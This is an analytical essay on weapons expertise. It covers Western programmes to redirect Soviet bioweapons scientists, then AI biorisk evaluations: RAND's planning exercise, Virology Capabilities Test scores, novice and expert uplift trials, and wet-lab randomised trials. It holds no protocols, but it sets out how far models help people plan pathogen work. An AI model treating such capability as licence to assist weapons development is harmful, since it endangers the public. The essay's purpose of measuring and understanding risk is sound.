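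*Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists collaborative research as one of four kinds of project in the American effort to reduce biological threats. The Pentagon also paid to improve security at collections of dangerous organisms and to dismantle equipment. At Stepnogorsk it spent $4 million removing the anthrax plant's machinery, but Luongo and colleagues note that this left many of the plant's scientists without work. Removing the machinery therefore reduced one danger but gave experienced people more reason to look for work elsewhere.

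### What the auditors could check

For its 2001 report, GAO examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the science centres were following their own monitoring rules. But those rules covered only scientists' time on the projects. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists worked on the projects for four and a half months or less, and some for only a few days. The State Department knew little about what they did for the rest of the year. Most probably had ordinary duties at their institutes, but the auditors had no right to check.

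The State Department also did not know how many scientists it was missing. About 6,500 senior weapons scientists of all kinds worked on American-funded projects in 2000, or between 9 and 22 per cent of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence had never submitted a proposal, although their staff had probably worked more closely on weapons than most grant recipients.

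Diverting the grants to weapons research would have been difficult. Smithson explains that each scientist had a separate bank account for the centre's payments, the centre bought all major equipment, and project managers had to present their accounts every three months before the next payment. A director who wanted a useful sum for secret work would have had to persuade nearly all the scientists at the institute to give up their pay. When one institute refused to let inspectors see equipment, the centre stopped its payments until it cooperated. Staff made more than 200 monitoring visits in 1997 and 1998 and reported only small problems, such as payments to cleaners who were not part of a project. Much of this reassuring account comes from employees of the centre, which also arranged interviews with grant recipients for Smithson.

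Alibek was more suspicious. He had seen a list of proposals from Biopreparat scientists in 1995 and thought that about half of them repeated, at least in part, research the institutes had already done. He also suspected managers of taking a share of the grants by having their scientists hire them as consultants. A scientist paid for finished work would have free time that auditors could not detect. American officials accepted that some projects might repeat earlier research, but said it could be worth paying to have secret work redone openly, because outsiders could then examine the results.

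GAO's most serious concern was that the grants might preserve the skills they were meant to redirect. Participants could later take those skills to the closed military institutes, and none of the safeguards would prevent it. The theory of communal knowledge strengthens this concern, because a team that stays together keeps know-how it would lose by breaking up. The programmes may therefore have lowered the risk that other states would get Soviet expertise while making it easier for Russia to keep its own. Tucker and Vogel replied that Russia would probably continue research on dangerous organisms anyway, and that joint projects at least let Americans see some of it. By 2000 the United States had some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes.

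### The Ball and Gerber survey

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tried to measure whether Western grants changed scientists' intentions. Deborah Ball was an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half of the respondents had received grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

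The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a December 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that 21 per cent of all respondents would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not. People with Western grants were also less willing to move than people who had only Russian ones. Women, older scientists and those who lived in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Previous weapons work made no difference to respondents' willingness to move.

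Most respondents felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and most approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad. Sixty-one per cent agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

The published percentages do not quite agree. If the two halves of the sample answered 12 and 25 per cent, the overall figure should be 18.5 per cent rather than 21, so the figures may come from slightly different questions or groups. This does not affect the main comparison. With about 300 people in each group, the 13-point gap would have a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way in a simple random sample. The true margin is probably larger, because colleagues at the same institute tend to have similar pay and prospects, but chance alone is unlikely to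 explain the gap.

The harder problem is that nobody assigned the grants at random. Scientists who won them probably had better foreign contacts, better English or more marketable research than those who did not, and might have had little interest in moving to Iran even without a grant. Comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants, who had also wanted to work with the West, would be fairer, but the 25 per cent figure combines those applicants with the larger group who never applied. Willingness was lower among scientists with Western grants than among those with only Russian grants, which is some evidence that the result does not just reflect skill at winning grants. However, scientists who sought Western partners may still have differed from colleagues who did not.

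Recipients also had more reason to hide their interest. To get American aid, institutes had to promise to avoid countries of concern, and the State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey. If the grants had changed nobody's mind, and a quarter of the scientists in each group were willing to go but half of the willing recipients denied it, the survey would have found 12.5 per cent among recipients and 25 per cent among the others. That is almost exactly the reported result. We can't tell from the answers how many people were being honest.

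The sample was also limited. Russia's nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey provides little information about the people who designed nuclear weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, a bigger problem is that the researchers chose scientists whose fields could relate to weapons, and not all of them had worked on any. The 21 per cent therefore comes from a wider group than former weapons scientists, but people with and without weapons experience gave similar answers, which suggests that the figure for former weapons scientists alone would not have been very different.

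Being willing to consider a job abroad is also very different from taking one. If 21 per cent of the 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists had been willing to consider a move, that would be about 1,050 people. The New York Times heard of at least five who had gone to Iran. Even if the true number of recruits was ten times as high, only about one in twenty of the willing scientists would have gone. Some of the rest may never have received an offer, and others may have changed their minds when they had to decide.

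### Why did so few leave?

Tucker and Vogel credited the programmes with helping to prevent a major exodus, and Shalkovskyi agreed that the programmes deserved at least part of the credit. Officials at three institutes told GAO they had refused suspicious offers because of their promise to the United States. American officials said they had classified evidence that the programmes had discouraged cooperation with states such as Iran at 15 or more institutes. This is plausible evidence that the grants influenced some decisions, although most of it comes from people who received the money or gave it out.

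The timing suggests that the grants were not the main reason few specialists sold their skills in the early years. The Moscow centre funded no research until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet collapse, and by 1996 only 4 per cent of its projects involved former biological weapons specialists. If these specialists had been waiting to sell their skills, many should have done so before the money arrived. The known approaches became more frequent from 1997, when American support for biologists was growing. Iran was also trying harder by then, so the increase does not show that the grants failed. The grants may have mattered more in the late 1990s than in the earlier years, when the fear of an exodus was greatest.

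Comparing institutes with and without grants would be more informative than the survey. At least 15 non-military biological institutes had received no money from the Moscow centre by 2000. If their scientists had left for Iran more often than scientists at similar institutes that had grants, that would be evidence that the grants worked. GAO visited only institutes that received American aid, so its interviews don't provide this comparison.

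Personal ties and loyalty probably kept many scientists at home. Tucker thought that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for an unfamiliar culture, even for much more money. Some scientists told Smithson that they had become more careful about their secrets after a series of apartment bombings in Russia killed about 280 people in 1999. The survey shows that not all scientists were loyal, but even those who were not could prefer civilian work in Russia to weapons work in a country such as Iran. Former weapons scientists found jobs in banking and computing, and Shalkovskyi cites an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated, ten left science for other work inside Russia. Those who did want to emigrate usually preferred the West, and the security service could stop people who knew state secrets from travelling. Parachini and colleagues argued that such barriers and disincentives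 kept the number of cases low, and that a simple model of supply and demand overlooks them.

Demand may have been weaker than governments feared. Igor Domaradsky, a former director at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a region of Russia. Neither replied, which is striking given his seniority, though China may have had no need of him or may have suspected a trap. Iran was willing to pay, but one or two interested governments could not have absorbed thousands of scientists.

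Lone recruits may have been of little use, as the theory of communal knowledge predicts. That could explain why recruits might achieve little, but it is a weaker explanation for why few people moved, because a government that expects a recruit to be useful will still make an offer. Iran went on making offers for years. The history of Iraq's chemical programme also suggests that a few experienced foreigners can help a state that already has capable staff. We can't judge whether the Russians were useful in Iran, because there is no reliable public account of what they worked on or what happened to that work afterwards.

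Few biological specialists left in the early 1990s, probably mainly because demand was weak and they had better alternatives. The grants probably helped more as Iran increased its efforts. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about expertise than it first appears. It would have been a good test if many states had hired experienced teams and then either failed or quickly succeeded, but the known cases involve a handful of people, and nobody outside the programmes concerned knows what they contributed.

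### Later schemes and what remains in 2026

The original need for grants declined as Russia recovered. According to Shalkovskyi, in 1999 and 2000 the Russian government gave science all the money promised in the budget for the first time since the Soviet collapse. In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the Moscow centre, and it left in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan and continued to work with other former Soviet states. Western governments lost a way to pay Russian weapons scientists and stay in contact with them.

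After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US State Department set up a similar but small scheme to employ Saddam Hussein's former weapons scientists in civilian work. It started another in Libya after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes at the end of that year. Iraq was a harder place for such a scheme than Russia because a Russian scientist had to move abroad to work for Iran, while an Iraqi specialist could join an armed group at home, and ties to family and country might not hold him back. It is unclear whether anyone had offered civilian work to Abu Malik, the Al Muthanna engineer who joined al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, or whether he would have taken it.

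The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, based in Kyiv, outlasted Russia's membership of the Moscow centre, but it has now lost its largest original donor, the United States. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, and the official list in the Federal Register includes the Kyiv centre. DW reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said some of the organisations were working against American interests. Two unnamed Western officials called the decision to leave the centre a tangible risk in the Kyiv Post's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*.

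By then the centre was doing more than paying former Soviet weapons scientists. In September 2025 it used European Union money to train emergency medical staff in Azerbaijan to respond to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). A scientist who was 35 when the Soviet Union collapsed is now about 70 and has probably not worked on weapons for more than thirty years. The people most likely to have current skills work in the Russian military institutes, and the science centres never had access to them.

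## Written tests: what AI models and their users can do on paper

No confirmed case shows what a former Soviet weapons scientist could have achieved by advising a foreign project from a distance. Advice from an AI model is easier to study, because researchers can set a written task and mark the result. The two main methods are benchmarks and uplift studies. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions given to a model alone, usually to compare its score with those of human experts. An *uplift study* tests people with and without access to a model. Benchmarks are easy to repeat for each new model, but uplift studies need participants who will work for hours or days, so most are small. Their results can differ, because a model may be able to provide information that its user never asks for or does not believe.

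### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise that used models from the summer of 2023. Small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. All of them had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. The plans made with a chatbot did not differ significantly from those made without one.

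The exercise could have detected only a very large effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts 15 teams of three people. Other summaries give 12, enough to cover four scenarios with three kinds of access. If there were 12, only four teams had each kind of access, and a standard ranking test would have found a significant benefit from one of the chatbots only if all four teams that had it outscored all four teams with the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged, in a passage quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that their method was sensitive to who was on each team.

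According to Walsh, RAND nevertheless concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The study was too small to support such a general claim, and the models it tested were soon out of date. In 2025, Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion in another RAND publication, but they relied on their own questioning of newer models and did not repeat the exercise.

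Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that come closer to repeating RAND's exercise. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude 4 models and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's exercise to better models. That is probably most of the explanation, but a model without safeguards also answers questions that an ordinary chatbot would refuse.

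### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot difficult laboratory work with viruses. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped to write its 322 questions. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, specialists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the specialists when given the same questions.

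The specialists' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for choosing all the correct ones and none of the others. If someone judges each of five statements correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others, their chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74 to the power of 5, or about 22 per cent. With 85 per cent accuracy on each statement, the chance is about 44 per cent, and with 90 per cent accuracy it is about 59 per cent. A modest advantage on each statement can therefore double the score. The 94 per cent figure is the share of people o3 beat, and does not show by how much.

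The specialists worked alone, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A virologist who got stuck in a real laboratory would probably ask a colleague, so testing groups of experts would be a fairer comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 for a study of how such groups do on the test.

Scores on the test rose quickly and then more slowly. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the best score on VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. Anthropic reported 57.4 per cent on the test for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59 per cent for the slightly older Mythos 5 in September. Differences of a few points mean little, because an update to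 the way Anthropic ran the test was enough to change which of two older models scored higher. It is unclear whether the questions that models still get wrong are very hard or have answers that experts would dispute.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do almost as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, which develops such models, gives scores for 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts. These scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which include questions with images. Even so, someone who wants answers at this level can get them without using a company's own service, where staff could notice dangerous questions and close the account.

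### Can a written test measure tacit knowledge?

VCT's designers wrote, in a passage quoted by eWeek, that the questions cover "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge". By "tacit" they seem to mean knowledge that experienced people have but rarely publish, which in Collins's terms is relational tacit knowledge. They cannot mean it literally, because a question with a written answer covers only what somebody has put into words, and that is explicit knowledge by definition. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* also refers to hard-to-find tacit knowledge and practical experience. Anthropic's 2025 article uses "tacit" just as broadly, for skills that are hard to put into words and for parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down.

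VCT is good evidence that models have picked up a lot of this unpublished knowledge. That weakens the strongest version of the theory, because virologists once learned much of it from colleagues and a model can now explain it to anyone.

VCT is poor evidence of skill at the bench. Specialists got about one question in five right, and a model with no laboratory experience got twice as many. If the test measured the ability to do the work, the specialists should have scored higher. Good virologists may succeed for reasons that a written question does not capture, such as noticing an odd result early. The questions also describe the problem in advance and offer a list of statements to judge. In a laboratory, the user must first see that something is wrong and then decide which details to report. A novice may leave out the detail that matters, as some of the laser builders' hosts did.

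AI Frontiers warns that such models could turn amateurs into capable threat actors. VCT alone cannot support this conclusion because no amateurs took part.

### What novices gained

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested amateurs. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, with or without models. The study had eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed 13 hours. Participants with models could compare answers from several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

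With models, the novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. That is about three and a half times as high, but they still got more than four in five answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an *odds ratio*, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one in the two groups.

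The gains varied from task to task. With models, the average score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent on VCT, and from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent on a similar test about human pathogens. Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 58.2 per cent without them and 53.4 per cent with them. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper for that task. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If having the paper explains the result, some of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which a good supervisor could also do.

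The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The table gives percentage scores for three of those four tests. The last column comes from Reflection AI, which used newer versions of the tests.

| Test | Experts with the internet | Novices with models (2025) | Best open-weight model alone (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 22 | 28 | 56 |
| Human pathogens | 31 | 41 | 61 |
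| Molecular biology | 33 | 25 | 59 |

None of the experts had an AI model, so the comparison does not show that a novice with one would match an expert with one. The experts also had little time, while Zhang and colleagues say their novices had ample time.

On most tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help. In the 2025 study, for example, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent on molecular biology, nearly twice the novices' 25.3. About 83 per cent of participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. This complicates Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that people without training cannot judge a model's advice and might accept bad advice, because these participants also seem to have rejected good advice. When participants with models said they were completely certain, they were correct only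 about 45 per cent of the time.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, on which novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. A few participants had found questions from this test published in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is only weak evidence that people improve on what a model can do alone.

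Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty with the models' safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and the figure is for safeguards from 2025.

### What trained biologists gained

The main evidence on expert uplift comes from system cards, the technical reports that AI developers publish with new models. In its April 2026 card, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, each of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete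 protocol, and even the best one written with Mythos Preview contained two critical errors.

Comparisons between models in this trial are less certain. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, and the others had three. The extra day may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

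Mythos Preview did about as well without the biologists, averaging 4.0 critical errors in five runs as an agent. The biologists' training therefore did not measurably improve the model's work on paper, perhaps because few of them knew this particular kind of virus well enough to find the model's mistakes. The same model scored 81 and 94 per cent on two automated virology tasks, above the 80 per cent that Anthropic considers notable, so a model can evidently score well on such tasks and still write a plan that would fail.

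Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate how much the model could help with weapons development, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Several experts found that the model helped most with subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

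An exercise in Anthropic's September 2026 card tested whether a model can make up for a missing specialist. Five biologists with PhD-level training each worked with an expert in using AI models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

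This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can fill gaps in a team's knowledge. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. But every team had a model, so the exercise could not measure how far the generalists would have fallen behind without one. The specialists still noticed some technical problems that the model had not raised. With only five teams, one unusually able person could also have changed the result.

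Anthropic's overall judgements go further than the results of these small trials. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, though it did not think the model crossed its threshold for new weapons. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommended that Anthropic run larger trials with people and obtain independent risk assessments. The September results describe an older model, because Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

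### Reflection's trial of November 2026

Reflection AI tested twenty people with much less training. None had any scientific education or had studied beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert marked their plans against 14 indicators of progress.

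Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI says the results are not statistically significant, yet concludes from them that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift directly. The zeros do suggest that the typical participant gained little, since someone with only the internet could not have scored lower. But an attack would need only one unusually capable person, and the participant who scored 56 may have been one. One such result among ten people is compatible with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

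Beam's low average does not show that it knew less than Kimi K3. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the human pathogens test. In a separate test, it refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 per cent. Refusals may therefore explain some of the gap between the groups, although chance could explain all of it.

These results look very different from those of Zhang and colleagues, but the tasks also differed. Novices in the earlier study answered many of the questions by judging a list of statements, while Reflection's participants had to write a whole plan from scratch. Being right about most individual steps may not be enough to get every step right. Reflection's participants also had less time than the longest tasks in the earlier study allowed, and each had only one model.

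### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons, and none of the comparisons described above between people with and without models involved a chemical task. Reflection AI tested models on WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to chemical weapons. The test's designers left out information they considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent, while random guessing would give 25 per cent. If the models guessed at random whenever they did not know an answer, they knew between about 45 and 71 per cent of the answers. Reflection gives no score for human chemists, so the results do not show whether the models know more than an ordinary chemistry graduate.

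The other evidence is expert opinion. For its April card, Anthropic consulted two people with extensive defensive expertise in chemical weapons, and says their findings were similar to those of the biologists. In September it had ratings of Mythos 5.1 from three chemistry experts. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero, the rating for a model no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The experts may have tried different scenarios, or some may have been better at questioning the model, but three ratings are too few to tell.

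The shortage of evidence matters because written advice may be more useful in chemistry than in biology. Aum Shinrikyo's record and Uglev's warning about the novichok agents both suggest that a trained chemist can do more with written instructions than a biologist can. A high score on a good chemistry test might therefore be better evidence of practical ability than the same score in virology. It would still be weak evidence that someone could run a plant, which is where Aum's chemical programme had some of its worst trouble.

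### Execution, teamwork and persistence

The written tests show that current models have a great deal of specialist biological knowledge, including some that specialists rarely write down, and that people can get at least part of it from them. A group that lacked only this knowledge would need an expert less than it would have a few years ago.

Anthropic notes that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work described in its trial is difficult even for experts. Paper trials may also miss some of what a model can contribute. Participants only write plans, so they never see a step fail and can't bring real results back to the model to ask what to try next. If models are most useful for diagnosing failures, as VCT scores suggest they might be, paper trials will understate their value to someone who has a laboratory.

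Most of these studies tested people working alone. RAND's study and the crop exercise used teams, but the members worked together for weeks at most. They had little time to build the communal knowledge of an established team, and the researchers did not test whether a model could replace that knowledge. A more useful comparison would give some teams a human specialist and others a model, then have all of them work on the same harmless project for several months.

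The studies also provide little evidence about persistence, since the trials after RAND's gave people at most about two days' work on a task. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models generally improved as they spent more time on a task, while those with only the internet hardly improved, so longer use might produce larger gains. But in their answers, the participants with models also expressed more frustration and more confidence. Over months of failed work, frustration might lead people to give up sooner, or confidence might keep them going.

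## Laboratory trials: what novices achieved with AI help

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of whether AI help carries over from written tasks to lab work. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a wet lab, to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

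Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A final chemical test detected the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the internet group.

These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. If the model had made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would have occurred by chance about one time in four. Because three people eventually succeeded without the model, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant even if all five people with the model had succeeded. Experts also helped anyone who was stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another question, and this may have narrowed the gap.

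The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed the volunteers down. The mistakes about the red button are evidence against the idea that a model with a camera can replace a colleague in the lab, though this was an early product.

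Anthropic ran an even smaller bench trial in 2025, with eight people, and reported no evidence of uplift, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). With so few participants, that result is no more decisive than the one from Los Alamos.

### Why researchers moved to the bench

AI developers could once argue that their models were safe because they scored lower than experts on biology tests. Luca Righetti, who built the risk model described earlier, explains in an article for the AI testing organisation METR that this argument failed once models outscored the experts. But a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

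Tests of written plans also leave open whether a novice could carry them out. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The institute also confirmed in the laboratory that some AI-written plans work, but a novice may still fail with a plan that works for someone trained.

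A *randomised controlled trial* can test what novices do with AI help. Researchers randomly assign recruits to work with or without the model, so the two groups should differ in talent and motivation only by chance. Both groups get the same tasks, and the judges do not know who had the model. The researchers then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found.

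The harmless task that stands in for weapons work also has to be hard enough to show a difference between the two groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most people without the model eventually completed it, although the experts' help may have made it look easier than it was.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They came in for four hours each weekday for eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

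The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four of its members later admitted to using them occasionally.

The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, make a harmless virus, and measure a quantity of genetic material. The middle three were the "core" tasks, because someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would need to do all of them. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and choose what they needed from a list that also contained irrelevant items. They could try as often as they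 liked, but worked alone and could not ask anyone for help, even online.

The researchers took unusual care to keep the comparison fair. They registered the main outcome before the trial, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and two couriers mixed the samples so that the assessors could not tell whose they were. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders, and its member companies might welcome a finding that their models give novices little help. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Kathleen Vogel, whose work on Soviet weapons stresses tacit knowledge, was also on the board.

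Hong and colleagues report that 4 of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models had made no difference, the AI group would have done at least this well relative to the internet group about 76 per cent of the time. The table gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
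|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Making a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The cell task came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group, a significant difference. People in the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This is fairly good evidence that AI helped with the cell task, although testing several tasks separately makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

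### What a low success rate does to the statistics

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which leaves very few successes to compare. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes, against the internet group's five, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, which would have given them about 90 per cent power. But the internet group's success rate was only 6.6 per cent. At that rate, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent, so it would have missed an improvement of that size nearly two times in three. It had 73 per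 cent power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. On the core tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the top of that range, the AI group's true rate would be about 17 per cent, roughly ten percentage points above the internet group's. Righetti's earlier scenario, in which the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic rises about sevenfold, also assumed a ten-point gain, though for a harder task and people with science degrees. The trial makes a gain that large look unlikely for mid-2025 models but does not quite exclude it.

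Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that almost nobody can do without AI. The Active Site trial in effect followed that principle, but a very hard task is informative only if the model enables many people to complete it. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, researchers learn little except that the model did not transform novices. The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe in detail how people use the models. That goes too far, because observing ten people, however closely, could not have put an upper limit on the effect. But it is good advice about what to record, and the later reanalysis of the Active Site trial depended on such records.

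The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at making the virus, only about four people in the whole trial would have managed both. At most about four would then have completed all three tasks, including the cells, but nine did. A few unusually able or persistent novices therefore account for most of the complete successes, and an average may not describe them well. The trial had too few of them to show whether AI helps them more or less than others.

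### Surprised experts

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast was a 12 per cent success rate without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, while the superforecasters' medians were 8 and 16 per cent. People who have long had a skill may forget how hard it was to learn, which could explain the virologists' error, but the sample was too small to be sure that they were worse at forecasting than the others.

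Experts also misjudged which tasks would be difficult. The trial's designers expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group completed it without a mentor or AI. This is evidence against the view that such tacit skills prevent beginners from doing lab work, and it fits SecureBio's claim that people can learn many of them in weeks. Assembling DNA and making the virus were much harder than the designers had expected.

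After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters gave a new estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This modest change seems about right, because the trial weakened the case for a large effect but left a small one possible.

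### Further along, but not finished

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far each participant got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. For each task, they estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that access to AI helped people get further. This is good evidence that the models gave some help, but it doesn't show how much. The results for the 21 steps are also not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

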